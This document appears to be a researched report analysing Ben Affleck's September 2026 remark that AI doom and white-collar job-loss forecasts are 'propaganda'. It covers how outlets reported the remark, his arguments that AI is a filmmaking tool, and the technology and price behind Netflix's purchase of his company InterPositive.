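# Ben Affleck's October 2026 claim that predictions of AI doom and job loss are propaganda

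## What Affleck said at Screentime and how it was reported

Ben Affleck is an American actor, director and screenwriter who also founded an AI company. On 30 September 2026, in an onstage interview in Los Angeles, he used the word "propaganda" for the common predictions that AI will kill everyone and that it will wipe out half of white-collar jobs. In the same conversation he said that films using AI employ as many people as before, or more. On 2 October Fortune ran both remarks in one headline, where the second looks like evidence for the first.

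Affleck was more involved in AI than most actors. InterPositive, the company he founded in 2022, makes AI tools for editing, colour, sound, visual effects and other post-production work. Netflix bought it in March 2026, reportedly for $587 million. TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026), published in August, is his entry in the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. He also had a film to promote. *Animals*, which he co-wrote and directed, was due on Netflix on 9 October, nine days after the interview. The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck says he used AI 'for lots of things' in 'Animals'* (2026) outlines the plot of the thriller, in which Affleck plays a Los Angeles mayoral candidate whose son is kidnapped.

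### The session

Screentime is Bloomberg's annual conference on the entertainment business. Bloomberg Media's press release, *Ben Affleck, Donna Langley, Tarek Mansour, Ted Sarandos, Mikey Shulman, Matt Belloni* (2026), gives the dates of the 2026 conference as 30 September and 1 October and the venue as Nya Studios in Los Angeles. Lucas Shaw, Bloomberg's managing editor for media and entertainment, hosted the conference and interviewed Affleck. The listed speakers also included Ted Sarandos, co-chief executive of Netflix. Bloomberg Live (2026) advertised the conference as a place "where creators and capital connect" and listed the effect of AI on creative work among its themes. It billed Affleck as chief executive of Artists Equity, his production company.

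Affleck spoke on 30 September, although most people who read about his remarks did so in October. *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026), which TheWrap published that same evening, says he was on stage on "Wednesday night", and the photo caption gives the date.

Those people read only a selection of Affleck's remarks, and the selections differ between outlets. Fore's (2026) Fortune article, *Ben Affleck says predictions that AI will wipe out jobs*, starts with the propaganda remark and then turns to *Animals*, while the A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) starts with the film and then covers his general view of AI. The quotations also vary a little. A sentence that ends "it sort of ruins it" in Fortune ends "it's sort of ruined, right?" in the A.V. Club. The meaning is the same in both, but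 the coverage is a poor guide to what he said first and to his exact wording.

### The "propaganda" sentence

Affleck's general view is that AI is "another form of computing". He uses the word "propaganda" while making that point, halfway through a long sentence about how people get over their fear of AI. As Fore quotes him, people first imagine AI as a "nebulous, abstract, terrifying alien". He then mimics the alarmed predictions ("It's going to kill us all, we're paperclips") and continues, "it's going to wipe out half of white-collar jobs, all this propaganda". He concludes that once people "actually see what it is", they find a technological advance that gives them tools.

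He had gone through this change of mind himself. The News International's *Ben Affleck drops his bold vision for AI's role in filmmaking* (2026) quotes more of what he told Bloomberg, apparently in the same interview, including his first reaction to AI: "I kind of had a heart attack." He recalled phoning his friend Matt Damon and telling him that they should make as many films as they could in the next few years, "because we're finished".

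Affleck was criticizing two ideas, which he alluded to without explaining. "We're paperclips" refers to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, in which a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the means of making them. The line about white-collar jobs resembles a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs within one to five years. Affleck's version omits "entry-level", which makes the forecast much larger than Amodei's.

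Three weeks earlier, TMZ's *Matt Damon Says A.I. is 'Big Thing to Worry About'* (2026) had reported that Affleck's friend Matt Damon thought the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the decade was something to lose sleep over.

In the quoted sentence, Affleck does not say who is spreading the propaganda or who benefits from it. The only reason he gives for thinking either prediction false is his suggestion that people who try the tools stop being afraid of them. That may well be true of the people he has in mind, but it is weak evidence against the predictions, because both concern what later systems might do and people learn little about those from trying a current editing tool.

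The longest quotations in Fortune and the A.V. Club match so closely that they probably come from one sentence. Fortune's ends at "technological advancement". In the A.V. Club, Affleck calls AI "another form of computing" and "a technological advancement", then adds that it is "in keeping with the longstanding series of technological improvements" that the film and television business has made. If this is one sentence, Fortune printed the first half, which mentions propaganda, and the A.V. Club printed the second, which mentions the film business. Affleck would then have been talking mainly about how people in his own trade come to accept a new tool, and criticizing two famous predictions in passing. His criticism was still general, since neither "kill us all" nor "white-collar jobs" refers only to Hollywood.

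### The magician and the schools

Shaw also asked about *Animals*. Affleck said that he had used AI "for lots of things" in the film but was "a little bit hesitant to point out what they are". He explained that film-makers are trying to "foster the illusion of reality", and compared himself to a magician who tells the audience before the show that "there's another bunny under here" and that a man in the seats is a plant. He added that the film was a good example of ethical use because it is "a very human movie".

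This is a fair reason to stay silent nine days before a premiere. A magician can still explain the trick after the show, and studios often publish footage of how they made their effects. But the silence weakens his argument somewhat, because *Animals* is the AI-assisted film he knows best, and his listeners could not learn from him which tasks the software did or who would have done them otherwise.

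Affleck does worry about AI, and the worries he volunteered were about education. "When I worry about AI, I worry about my kids in school," he said. He then mentioned a 30% rise over three years in the number of A grades that colleges give, "learned helplessness" and responsible use. Psychologists use "learned helplessness" to describe people who stop trying because they have repeatedly found that effort changes nothing. Affleck seems to use it more loosely, for students who rely on AI until they can no longer do the work alone.

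Fore gives no source for the 30% figure. Even if it is right, it could have several causes: students handing in work that AI wrote, students learning more with AI's help, or teachers grading more leniently. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the worry, though the worry may still be sound. The passage is mainly useful here for interpreting Affleck's other remarks. Fore's summary that Affleck thinks "growing fears surrounding AI" are largely propaganda is too broad. Affleck applied the word to two specific predictions, and he voiced fears of his own within a few minutes of doing so. Those fears are consistent with his view of AI as a kind of computing, since they are all about people using a tool badly.

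### The jobs remark and the headline

Affleck made the remark about employment in another part of the talk, about Hollywood. He said he had not seen studios use AI just to "smash costs or do heinous things". According to Fore's transcription, he then said, "It's being used on films now where they have the same number of people", and corrected himself: "in fact, more people technically are being employed".

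In that sentence, Affleck was comparing the number of people working on films that use AI with the number he would expect on films made without it. He was not talking about employment in the economy, or even in the film industry as a whole, which also depends on how many films get made. He hedged with the word "technically", and the quotation does not show what he meant by it. He might have been counting people without counting the hours or weeks each of them works.

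Fortune's headline says Affleck calls predictions that AI "will wipe out jobs—or kill us all" propaganda, then quotes him: "In fact, more people technically are being employed". The headline shortens his "half of white-collar jobs" to "jobs" and moves the death of everyone, which he had mentioned first, into an aside. It also omits that the quotation was about film crews and presents it as his reason for dismissing the predictions. Anyone who reads only the headline will suppose that Affleck cited rising employment in general as proof that the job-loss forecasts are wrong.

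He may believe that, but his remark could not support it. Even if every film using AI this year hires a few more people than it otherwise would have, a law firm could still hire no trainees next year, and a bank could close a department the year after. An observation about current film productions doesn't refute a forecast about office work in the coming years. The number of people working on a film also has no bearing on whether AI will "kill us all".

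Fore's article is more careful than its headline. It quotes the jobs remark in the context of Hollywood and immediately follows it with Labor Department figures showing that employment in film and video production has fallen over the past decade. The shorter title shown in browser tabs ends at the word "propaganda" and omits the quotation. The problem is only in the longer headline, which appears at the top of the page and when someone shares the article.

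### Other outlets

Fox News's *Ben Affleck rejects 'propaganda' opposing AI, insists emerging technology will help filmmakers* (Wulfsohn, 2026), published about an hour before Fortune's article, made a different change by presenting the propaganda as opposition to AI instead of as a pair of predictions. The two differ because a person can expect AI to destroy a great many jobs and still favour it, or even build it for a living, as Amodei does. The summary under the Fox headline does place the "propaganda" in Hollywood, and it describes AI as an addition to the film industry that threatens neither directors nor jobs.

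The A.V. Club, an entertainment site, left out Affleck's remarks about propaganda and jobs and criticized him as a salesman. Its writer put "ethical" in quotation marks in the headline, called the subject of AI a "live grenade" that Affleck had thrown into his own production, and said he would naturally praise his own use of AI, since Netflix had bought his company. The article also says that "a well-trained employee" might otherwise do the tools' work for money and benefits, which is an objection to the substance of what Affleck said about jobs, though made in passing and without figures.

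Fortune covered the interview as a statement about the fate of humanity, but much of the film press treated it as an interview about a thriller and left out the predictions. GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* and the Express Tribune both report the secrecy about *Animals* and mention neither extinction nor white-collar work. Cheng led with Affleck's denial of a claim Damon had made on a podcast in January, that Netflix wanted films to restate their plots for distracted viewers. Affleck told Shaw that he had never met anyone who had received "a note that idiotic".

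### What the word "propaganda" leaves open

People who call a message propaganda usually mean that others spread it because it serves them, and also that it is false, or at least that nobody should believe it. In this report, the word means only a message that someone spreads to serve an interest, whether or not it is true. Showing that such a message is false or shouldn't be believed takes a separate argument.

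A roofer who knocks on a homeowner's door and says her roof leaks would benefit if she believed him, but he may still be right. She can find out by looking in the attic.

The roofer's motive affects how strong his word is as evidence. Suppose three in ten roofs on the street leak. If he tells every owner that their roof leaks, his word carries no information, and the chance that a given roof leaks is still 30%. Now suppose he says it to all the owners of leaking roofs and half the owners of sound ones. Out of every ten owners, an average of three hear it truly and 3.5 hear it falsely, so the chance of a leak for an owner who hears it is 3 out of 6.5, or about 46%. His word is then weaker evidence than an honest roofer's, but it still makes a leak more likely. It would be evidence that the roof is *sound* only if he were more likely to say "it leaks" to owners of sound roofs than to owners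 of leaking ones, and self-interest alone gives him no reason to do that.

If Affleck could show that everyone who warns of extinction or mass unemployment profits from the warning, their word should count for less, perhaps for nothing. The likelihood of the predictions would then depend on the remaining evidence. The same reasoning applies to Affleck, who had sold an AI company in March and had a film made with AI coming out the following week.

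## Affleck's case that AI is a tool for filmmakers

At Screentime, Affleck dismissed both predictions in half a sentence, but he had been arguing for almost two years that AI is a tool for filmmakers. He made the case at an investor conference on 13 November 2024, of which CNBC published an unofficial transcript, and at greater length on 16 January 2026, when he and Matt Damon were guests on episode *#2440* (2026) of The Joe Rogan Experience podcast. In October, he returned to it in interviews with The Hollywood Reporter and GQ while promoting *Animals*.

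Affleck argues that AI will become one more tool for film-makers, much like visual effects. Language models write badly, he argues, because their output tends towards the average, while good films come from taste and experience of life, which software lacks. He also argues that new technology spreads slowly, which gives film-makers time to adapt, and that as it spreads it makes films cheaper, so studios make more of them. In his view, the people who predict the end of work mostly want to impress investors.

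It matters which kind of AI Affleck means. The Ankler's *Why Did Ben Affleck Start an AI Company in Secret?*, a March 2026 column, distinguishes models that generate new video, such as OpenAI's Sora, from software that adjusts lighting or speeds up editing, and both from digital doubles of actors. Affleck's company, InterPositive, made software for lighting and editing. He had kept the company quiet, so when he spoke on CNBC and Rogan's podcast, he knew the tools better than his listeners realised and had a financial stake in them.

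### Averages and taste

Affleck told Rogan that what ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes is bad because "by its nature it goes to the mean, to the average". He said a writer might still use one for small problems, such as finding a reason for a letter to arrive two days late. In 2024 he had said of AI that "nothing new is created", and compared it to a craftsman who learns to make Stickley furniture, a plain American style, by watching someone else and imitating the technique.

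His evidence is partly experience. He has read what the models write and can't stand it, and an Oscar-winning screenwriter's opinion of dialogue deserves some weight. His explanation is shakier. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text by giving each possible word a probability, which is different from computing an average. Someone who understands a fair die gives each face a one-in-six chance rather than predicting the mean, 3.5. Similarly, a model that has learned a strange poet's style well will give strange words a higher probability. Much of the blandness probably comes from later training, in which developers push a model towards answers that people rate highly, and developers could change that training.

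When Affleck said that AI creates nothing new, his interviewer, David Faber, answered "Not yet", and Affleck agreed. He was right to agree. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams published in October 2026, refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science with a proof produced by an AI model at Anthropic. But AI's success with proofs is weak evidence of how well it will write screenplays. Because a computer can check a proof, developers can let a model make thousands of attempts and reward the ones that work, but nobody has a comparable test for a good scene.

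Affleck says AI lacks taste. "Craftsman is knowing how to work," he said in 2024. "Art is knowing when to stop." No Film School's *Ben Affleck and Matt Damon Tear Apart the Myth of AI* recounts an example Damon gave on the podcast. In *The Smashing Machine*, Dwayne Johnson's character pulls a hospital sheet over his head after an overdose, a scene that left Damon in tears. Damon asked Johnson where it came from, and Johnson recalled his father's struggles with substance abuse and his mother pulling a sheet over her head when she learned she had lung cancer. Affleck said no AI could do that.

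The anecdote explains how Johnson came up with the gesture, but someone else might have thought of it in another way, and writers often write well about grief they have never experienced. Damon was also crying before he heard about Johnson's parents, so he didn't need to know that history to be moved by the scene.

He did know that he was watching a person, though, and Rogan based a better argument on that. Rogan said that as AI becomes more common, people will appreciate human-made things more. This argument depends on what audiences want, so it could hold even if a model could produce the same scene. But it only protects work that audiences notice. Few viewers will pay extra for lighting that someone corrected by hand, and Affleck thinks that good AI work in post-production is invisible: "if you can tell what it is, like, you've ruined it". A preference for human work might therefore keep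 Johnson employed without helping the person who cleans up the background of his scenes.

Affleck has also grown more confident. In 2024 he said that AI "currently" lacked taste and would "for a meaningful period of time", and that "if everything gets replaced", films would be among the last. By October 2026 he doubted that films "where you just type things and things come out" would ever find an audience that cared, according to *Ben Affleck explains his 'simple' approach to AI* (2026), which quotes The Hollywood Reporter. His new reason was that the tools give much better results when filmmakers use them.

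That is probably true today, but it's harder to say how long it will stay true. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a strong player working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved, and the human partner stopped adding much.

### How fast new technology spreads

Affleck told Rogan that "adoption is slow" and "incremental". He supported this by comparing AI first to electricity and then to earlier film techniques. Spencer Tracy and Katharine Hepburn sat in a car while a painted background moved behind them, and filmmakers later used computers to multiply the orcs in *The Lord of the Rings* and the stadium crowd in *Invictus*. Affleck sees AI as the next of these techniques. Fox News quotes him as saying that actors could perform in their parkas on a set and appear to be at the North Pole, which would save "a lot of money, a lot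 of time".

Affleck's electricity example supports his case more strongly than he showed. The economist Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors didn't supply half of American factories' mechanical power until about four decades after the first central power stations opened. Owners had to rebuild their factories before the motors paid off. Studios' contracts, union agreements and habits might slow their adoption of AI in a similar way.

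Software needs no new building, however, and ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* gives 1.2 billion for all its products in September 2026. Affleck would answer that most people use AI as a companion to chat with at night, and that no work comes of it, but he gave no figures. The technology writer M.G. Siegler went through the podcast remarks in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI* and mostly approved of them, but found this one too dismissive.

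User numbers don't settle how quickly firms are adopting AI either, because a firm can buy its staff a chatbot and change nothing else. Affleck's own remarks are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. In 2024 he said that AI was going to "hammer" the visual effects business, "and it already is". If he was right, one part of his own industry adopted AI quickly. Slow adoption also only counts against forecasts with short deadlines, since electricity took forty years to transform factories but did transform them.

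### Cheaper films and more of them

Affleck's most developed argument is economic. He expected AI "eventually" to cut production costs by 30%, and he thought the saving would lead to more production. Viewers might get two seasons of *House of the Dragon* in a year instead of one. He reasoned that a few big companies compete for the same audience, so if demand and spending stay the same, they should make more shows. He also thought lower costs would let in newcomers who want to make the next *Good Will Hunting*, the film that made his and Damon's names. He put its budget at $12 million.

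Affleck also hoped AI would bring in new income. A fan might pay $30 for a custom episode of *Succession*, or buy an Iron Man "pack" and appear as the character in short videos. He wanted these sales to replace DVD sales, whose decline he said had taken 15–20% out of the film-making economy.

The arithmetic works if spending stays the same. Suppose a studio spends $100 million a year on films that cost $10 million each, so it makes ten. If AI cuts the cost to $7 million, the studio can make about 14. It still pays the same total to crews, actors and suppliers, but their shares may change. Suppose effects used to take $2.5 million of each budget and now take $0.5 million, with the other $1 million of savings coming from elsewhere. The studio's yearly spending on effects drops from $25 million to about $7 million, so effects artists do much worse. Its spending on everything else rises from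 $75 million to about $93 million, so almost everyone else does better.

But Affleck gave a reason to doubt the assumption in the same interview. He said buyers had cut their spending by 20–25% since the 2023 Hollywood strikes. If the studio's budget fell by a quarter, it could make just under 11 of the cheaper films, so audiences would get slightly more to watch while the people who make the films would share a quarter less money. A company could also pay what it saves to its shareholders instead of making more films.

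Berger (2024), in *Ben Affleck says AI can't 'replace human beings making films'*, contrasted Affleck's optimism with a survey of 300 entertainment leaders. Three-quarters of them said that AI tools had supported the elimination, reduction or consolidation of jobs at their companies. The survey was commissioned by the Animation Guild and the Concept Art Association, whose members stand to lose such jobs. A company that merged two posts could also give the same answer as one that closed a department. Still, the survey shows that some of the savings came from spending less on staff by 2024.

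### The visual effects workers

Affleck had predicted this. "I wouldn't like to be in the visual effects business," he said on CNBC. "They are in trouble." He added that "maybe it shouldn't take a thousand people to render something" (rendering is when computers turn digital models and scenes into finished images). He had also long thought that film sets were overstaffed, and recalled asking the director David Fincher during *Gone Girl* what all these people were doing there when about ten of them were making the film.

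By January 2026, Affleck had changed his example from a thousand people to "500 guys in Singapore making $2 an hour" on a superhero film, and he said AI would make their work much easier. At Screentime in September, he said that films using AI employed as many people as before, or more. In October, he told The Hollywood Reporter that his tools were not about "replacing anybody, ever".

These remarks don't directly contradict each other. In 2024 he was mostly forecasting, and at Screentime he was describing films in production now. Studios also hire outside companies for much of their effects work, so a producer could keep the same crew on set while a contractor abroad lays people off. If Affleck was counting only the crew he sees, both remarks could be accurate. He may also have meant that "replacing anybody" isn't his purpose in using the tools, even if some people lose work because of them.

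His theory of cheaper films doesn't support what he said at Screentime, though. It predicts more films with fewer people on each, and so perhaps as many jobs across the industry. Wages are a large part of what a film costs, so it is hard to cut the budget by 30% and keep everyone. It's possible if the savings come from expenses such as flights to the North Pole, or if directors spend the savings on more ambitious scenes. But then the more ambitious film is no cheaper, which leaves no money for the extra production he promised.

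### Valuations and the plateau

Affleck didn't say at Screentime who was spreading the propaganda, but in January he had told Rogan that much of the talk about AI changing everything in two years came from people "trying to justify valuations around companies", who needed a story big enough to warrant their spending on data centres. This was his explanation for predictions that there will be "no more work". He attributed the fear that AI will "wipe everything out" to a general sense of "existential dread", which isn't propaganda.

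Siegler thought Affleck was too flippant about the companies' motives. He wrote that some of the spending may be a Ponzi scheme, but that the technology is moving very fast and each company is rationally trying to position itself to win. Affleck needed to show more than a motive, and the only figures he gave in this part of his case compared GPT-5 with GPT-4. He said GPT-5 was about 25% better and cost about four times as much in electricity and data, so progress was "sort of leveling off".

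He didn't say what the 25% measured. The claim was understandable in January, a few months after many users had responded to GPT-5 by asking for the older model back, but it has held up poorly since. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, the best AI score rose from about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% then, and thirteen months later Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

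Developers also track how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which they call its loss. Using OpenAI's data, the evaluation group METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. By this measure, the progress that Affleck thought was slowing has sped up.

Affleck may still be right that further gains take more computing and more money. Siegler agreed with him on this, and each new leading model may well cost more to build than the last. But Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the price of any given level of ability has been dropping about 13-fold a year. A studio that only needs a model good enough for a particular job will care more about that price.

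None of these measurements tests whether AI can write a moving scene, so they don't refute Affleck's argument from taste. His argument against the job-loss forecasts is weaker, because without his claim that AI is plateauing, it rests only on the forecasters' motive.

### *Animals* and the rules he wants

Affleck was coy at Screentime about the AI in *Animals*, but he was discussing it by the time the film came out. In *Ben Affleck on 'Radically' Reworking 'Animals'*, Chitwood (2026) interviewed him for TheWrap days before the release, partly about what he had used AI for. He described "a discrete set of tools" and "another interesting post tool", meaning post-production, to The Hollywood Reporter.

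InterPositive designed its first model to handle problems such as missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting, according to a statement Affleck wrote for Netflix in March, quoted by The A.V. Club. He said that his team had deliberately kept the datasets small and trained the models on film-making techniques "rather than performances". According to The Ankler, the tools learn from a production's own footage. Affleck also told The Hollywood Reporter that the company had built its own dataset because he wouldn't use a system trained on copyrighted work.

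Training an AI tool only on footage the tool's owners have the right to use answers the complaint that AI companies take artists' work without asking. It doesn't answer the worry about jobs, because the tool can still do in an afternoon what took an effects artist a week.

Much of the rest of Affleck's case relies on guild rules and the law. He told Rogan that the guilds would "manage this" and already had guidelines on how many union extras a production must use. He also said that actors can sue if someone sells their likeness without permission. Siegler replied that some actors will want to license their likeness, particularly those still trying to break through. Guild rules are also little use to people outside the guilds, who presumably include the 500 workers in Singapore.

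TIME reported in August 2026 that Affleck had recently signed on to the Creators Coalition on AI, which campaigns for more rules. Eighteen film, television and media professionals founded the group, which launched with more than 500 signatories, according to PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026). One of the founders, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, said that the threat came from the "unethical business practices" of big AI companies and "not from generative AI as a technology". Affleck appears to share this view. He told The Hollywood Reporter that he wanted AI in the hands of companies that have signed union agreements, because if filmmakers shun it, others will dominate it.

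The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists the coalition's four main aims, which include consent and pay for training data, safeguards against deepfakes, and the protection of jobs in the industry. People don't usually organise to protect jobs they think are safe. Affleck may have signed mainly for the other aims, and in any case the forecast he called "propaganda" was about office work. But his signature fits better with his 2024 statement that effects workers were in trouble than with his current claim that his tools will never replace anybody.

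### AGI and Skynet

Affleck made his strongest claim in the GQ interview. Kaiser's *Ben Affleck: AI is not going 'to turn on Skynet'* (2026), a post on the gossip site Celebitchy, quotes it in its headline, along with his words "that's not going to happen". Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers and tries to exterminate humanity.

He had been more cautious on CNBC. "I worry about AGI," he said, meaning artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a person's mind can do. "I don't think you should have untethered artificial intelligence." He was less worried about video models because they were "contained". That distinction was sensible, since a program that relights a shot cannot act on the world beyond the shot. In 2026 he ruled out Skynet altogether, though the AI he had been building and selling was still the contained kind.

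## The sale of his company to Netflix and the charge of self-interest

Affleck ran InterPositive as chief executive for about four years before Netflix bought it. The sale is the obvious reason to distrust what he said at Screentime, and how much distrust it justifies depends partly on what the company makes. Someone selling software that makes films without crews would have a stronger motive to play down job losses than someone selling a better way to fix the lighting.

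### What InterPositive makes

Netflix's announcement of the sale, *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, includes Affleck's account of how the company began. In 2022 he looked at the AI models then appearing in film production and thought they fell short on things that matter to a cinematographer, such as how a lens distorts a scene or how light shifts across it. He and a small team began by filming their own training material on a soundstage, with everything a full production would have.

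Filming the footage themselves avoided copyright trouble and probably gave them better information about each shot. A clip from the internet rarely comes with details of which lens the crew used or where the lamps stood. On a soundstage, a crew can record those details, then shoot the scene again with one thing changed.

A patent the company received in December 2025 shows how a model can learn from such notes. It names Affleck as the inventor, under his birth name, Benjamin Geza Affleck-Boldt. Follows (2026) went through all 68 pages in *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company*. The patent covers a "captioner", a model that describes the camerawork in footage. Where most vision models would report that a clip shows a dog, the captioner would describe a low camera moving forward, a long lens that makes the background look close behind the dog, and focus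 on the dog alone.

To train the captioner, the system splits video clips into frames, converts them into a form the model can process, and labels each one with the focal length, camera movement, framing and distance to the subject. After enough labelled examples, the model can label new footage. It also learns parallax, the way near objects cross the picture faster than distant ones when the camera moves. That would help when putting a new background behind an actor, because a background that moves at the wrong speed looks fake.

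The captioner can only be part of the product, because a caption doesn't change the film. But developers commonly use clips paired with written descriptions to train models that generate or alter video. If the descriptions use cinematographers' terms, the model can take instructions in those terms. Affleck wrote that he wanted a vocabulary "that matched the language cinematographers and directors already spoke".

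All of this produces a base model, which has learned how lenses and lights behave in general. The next step requires footage from a particular film. Gestión's *Netflix compra empresa del actor Ben Affleck por US$ 587 millones* (2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, describes models built on a production's dailies, the unedited footage a crew shoots each day. From the dailies, a model can learn how the film looks, including its actors, sets and light. The filmmakers then use the model in post-production.

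Suppose a director shoots a quarrel in a kitchen over two days, and the second day is cloudy, so the room goes dark whenever the editor cuts to that day's footage. The software can relight those shots to match the first day's. It can also reframe a shot that is too wide, or replace the view through the window. If the scene makes no sense without a shot of a character putting her keys on the table, and the crew never filmed one, the software can try to generate it from what it has learned about the rest of the scene.

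A text-to-video model such as OpenAI's Sora instead generates a clip from a typed description, using patterns in a huge collection of other people's videos, so nobody has to film anything. Bloomberg Law's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026) describes InterPositive's software as a tool for a film in post-production, not for creating one from scratch.

That difference is smaller than it sounds, because if no camera recorded the keys, the software generated the shot, no matter what footage it was trained on. Netflix told its shareholders in April that it had bought InterPositive to give creators "a broader set of GenAI tools". GenAI is short for generative AI, the category that includes Sora.

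It also matters more to some film workers than to others. The tool needs dailies, which a crew has to shoot, so the people on set keep most of their work. Artists who relight shots by hand may not, and neither may the crew a producer would have called back for a day to film the keys. Newsshooter, a filmmaking equipment site, noted that InterPositive doesn't work on prompts, but still wrote that it "certainly looks like" the tool would replace a lot of people's jobs. Follows thought the patent supported the company's stated aim of enhancing filmmaking, and doubted that many filmmakers would object to a model that gives them useful information about their footage. He is probably right about that model, the captioner, but the worry about jobs is mostly about relighting, backgrounds and missing shots.

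### What Netflix paid

Netflix announced its purchase of InterPositive on 5 March 2026 without giving a price. Bloomberg put the company's staff at about a dozen, and Follows put it at 16. On 11 March, Bloomberg Law's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with the deal, who said that the cash price was somewhat below $600 million and that the owners would earn more if the company met certain performance targets.

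Netflix published the actual price within weeks, but did not name InterPositive beside it. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to the US financial regulator for January to March, recorded one completed acquisition, made in March for about $587 million in cash. Netflix's shareholder letter for the same quarter named InterPositive as a purchase, so there is little doubt that the figure refers to that company. Fortune (2026) still gave the price as "up to $600 million" on 16 July. Netflix filed its next quarterly report the following day, and Manfredi (2026), in *Netflix Paid $587 Million in Cash for Ben Affleck's AI Startup InterPositive*, reported the figure as news. In October, Fore wrote that Netflix had "reportedly" paid $587 million, which was more cautious than necessary.

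So the price was all cash. This is supported by Netflix's cash-flow statement, which shows $585.7 million spent on acquisitions in the first quarter. Buyers usually subtract any cash the acquired company held from this figure, which may explain why it differs slightly from the price.

It is harder to tell whether Netflix owes the sellers anything more. Netflix mentions no later payments in its note on the acquisition. American accounting rules require a buyer to include in the price an estimate of what it will probably owe the sellers later. Netflix paid almost all of the $587 million in the first quarter, so the price can't include much for later payments. But if a seller gets a later payment only by staying on to work for the buyer, the rules count it as pay for that work, not as part of the price. The performance payments that Bloomberg described could be of this kind.

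If $600 million was the most Netflix could pay in total, as Variety India understood it, then at most about $13 million remains unpaid, or roughly 2%. Bloomberg's wording could also mean, though this is less likely, that the performance payments come on top of the $600 million. TechRadar treated the July filing as confirmation of Bloomberg's story, but the filing confirms only the deal's approximate size and that Netflix paid in cash.

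Affleck's share of the money is also not public. TheWrap's *Netflix to Pay Up to $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI Company* counts him among InterPositive's investors, which implies that there were others. TechRadar called the company "Affleck-owned", while No Film School's *Ben Affleck’s AI Startup Reportedly Cost Netflix $600 Million* called it "co-founded" by him, but neither gave the size of his stake. The law firm Willkie (2026) announced that it had represented both the company and Affleck in the sale, but did not say how the proceeds were divided.

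The $587 million was the price of InterPositive, and Affleck presumably received a large but unknown part of it. Fore cites a celebrity-wealth website's estimate that he is worth $300 million, which is probably less than the sale would have left him after tax if he had owned the whole company. The estimate is poor evidence that he owned less, though, because such sites mostly guess.

Netflix paid between $37 million and $49 million per employee for InterPositive, depending on which staff count is right. Netflix's other spending helps explain the purchase. Fortune put its projected spending on films and shows at $20 billion, and a tool that saved 3% of that for one year would recover the purchase price. Fortune also reported that Netflix had already made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast and at half the cost. Netflix could easily afford the purchase that quarter because it had just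 received a $2.8 billion termination fee, almost five times the purchase price, after losing its bid for Warner Bros. Discovery.

The whole InterPositive team moved to Netflix, and Affleck became a senior adviser. In the announcement, Netflix's chief content officer, Bela Bajaria, wrote that new tools should not "replace the work of writers, directors, actors, and crews". Netflix can mean this and still want the tools to save money, if it spends the savings on more films. But No Film School's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Backed Startup* was right that people should judge the company by what it does over the following years rather than by this statement.

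### How the sale shaped the coverage

By October, journalists had been writing about Affleck as an AI entrepreneur for seven months, and they disagreed about him. The Ankler's column in March treated the purchase as an example of a wider hypocrisy in which stars publicly warn that AI could take their jobs while privately investing in it. Tangermann, in *Netflix Buys Startup That Modifies Footage Using AI*, thought the deal would do little to calm fears about AI undermining human actors, although he found the tools closer to effects software than to text-to-video "slop". He also quoted a Reddit user who hated "everything AI is doing to the world" but made an exception for this tool because it was useful to filmmakers and wasn't taking jobs. When the price came out in July, TechRadar's writer called the purchase another reason to cancel a Netflix subscription.

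The Ankler's charge doesn't fit Affleck especially well. He had warned that effects workers were in trouble, but mostly he had told people to worry less about AI, and his investment was consistent with that. After Screentime, the complaint was nearly the opposite, that he was praising a product he had sold.

Fore mentions the sale early, in the caption under the main photograph. A single sentence there reports that Affleck thinks fears of AI wiping out humanity are overblown and that he sold his AI startup for $587 million. In the article, the sale comes straight after the "propaganda" quotation. Fore never accuses Affleck of speaking for money, but the placement lets readers draw that conclusion. The sale is relevant, and leaving it out would have been worse. But the caption pairs the sale with his view on extinction, where his financial interest is weakest.

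Fore also names other Hollywood figures who want the industry to embrace AI, including the director James Cameron, who joined the board of Stability AI in 2024, and the actor Natasha Lyonne, who co-founded an AI film studio. They may all know more about the tools than their critics do, but their agreement with Affleck is weaker support than it first appears because they all have something to gain from AI.

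Jarrod Jones of The A.V. Club accused Affleck of self-interest openly, and with more jokes. He reminded Affleck, who has played Batman, of a comic in which Batman builds an AI to spy on people with superpowers and a villain takes it over. InterPositive can't spy on anyone, so the joke isn't evidence about it.

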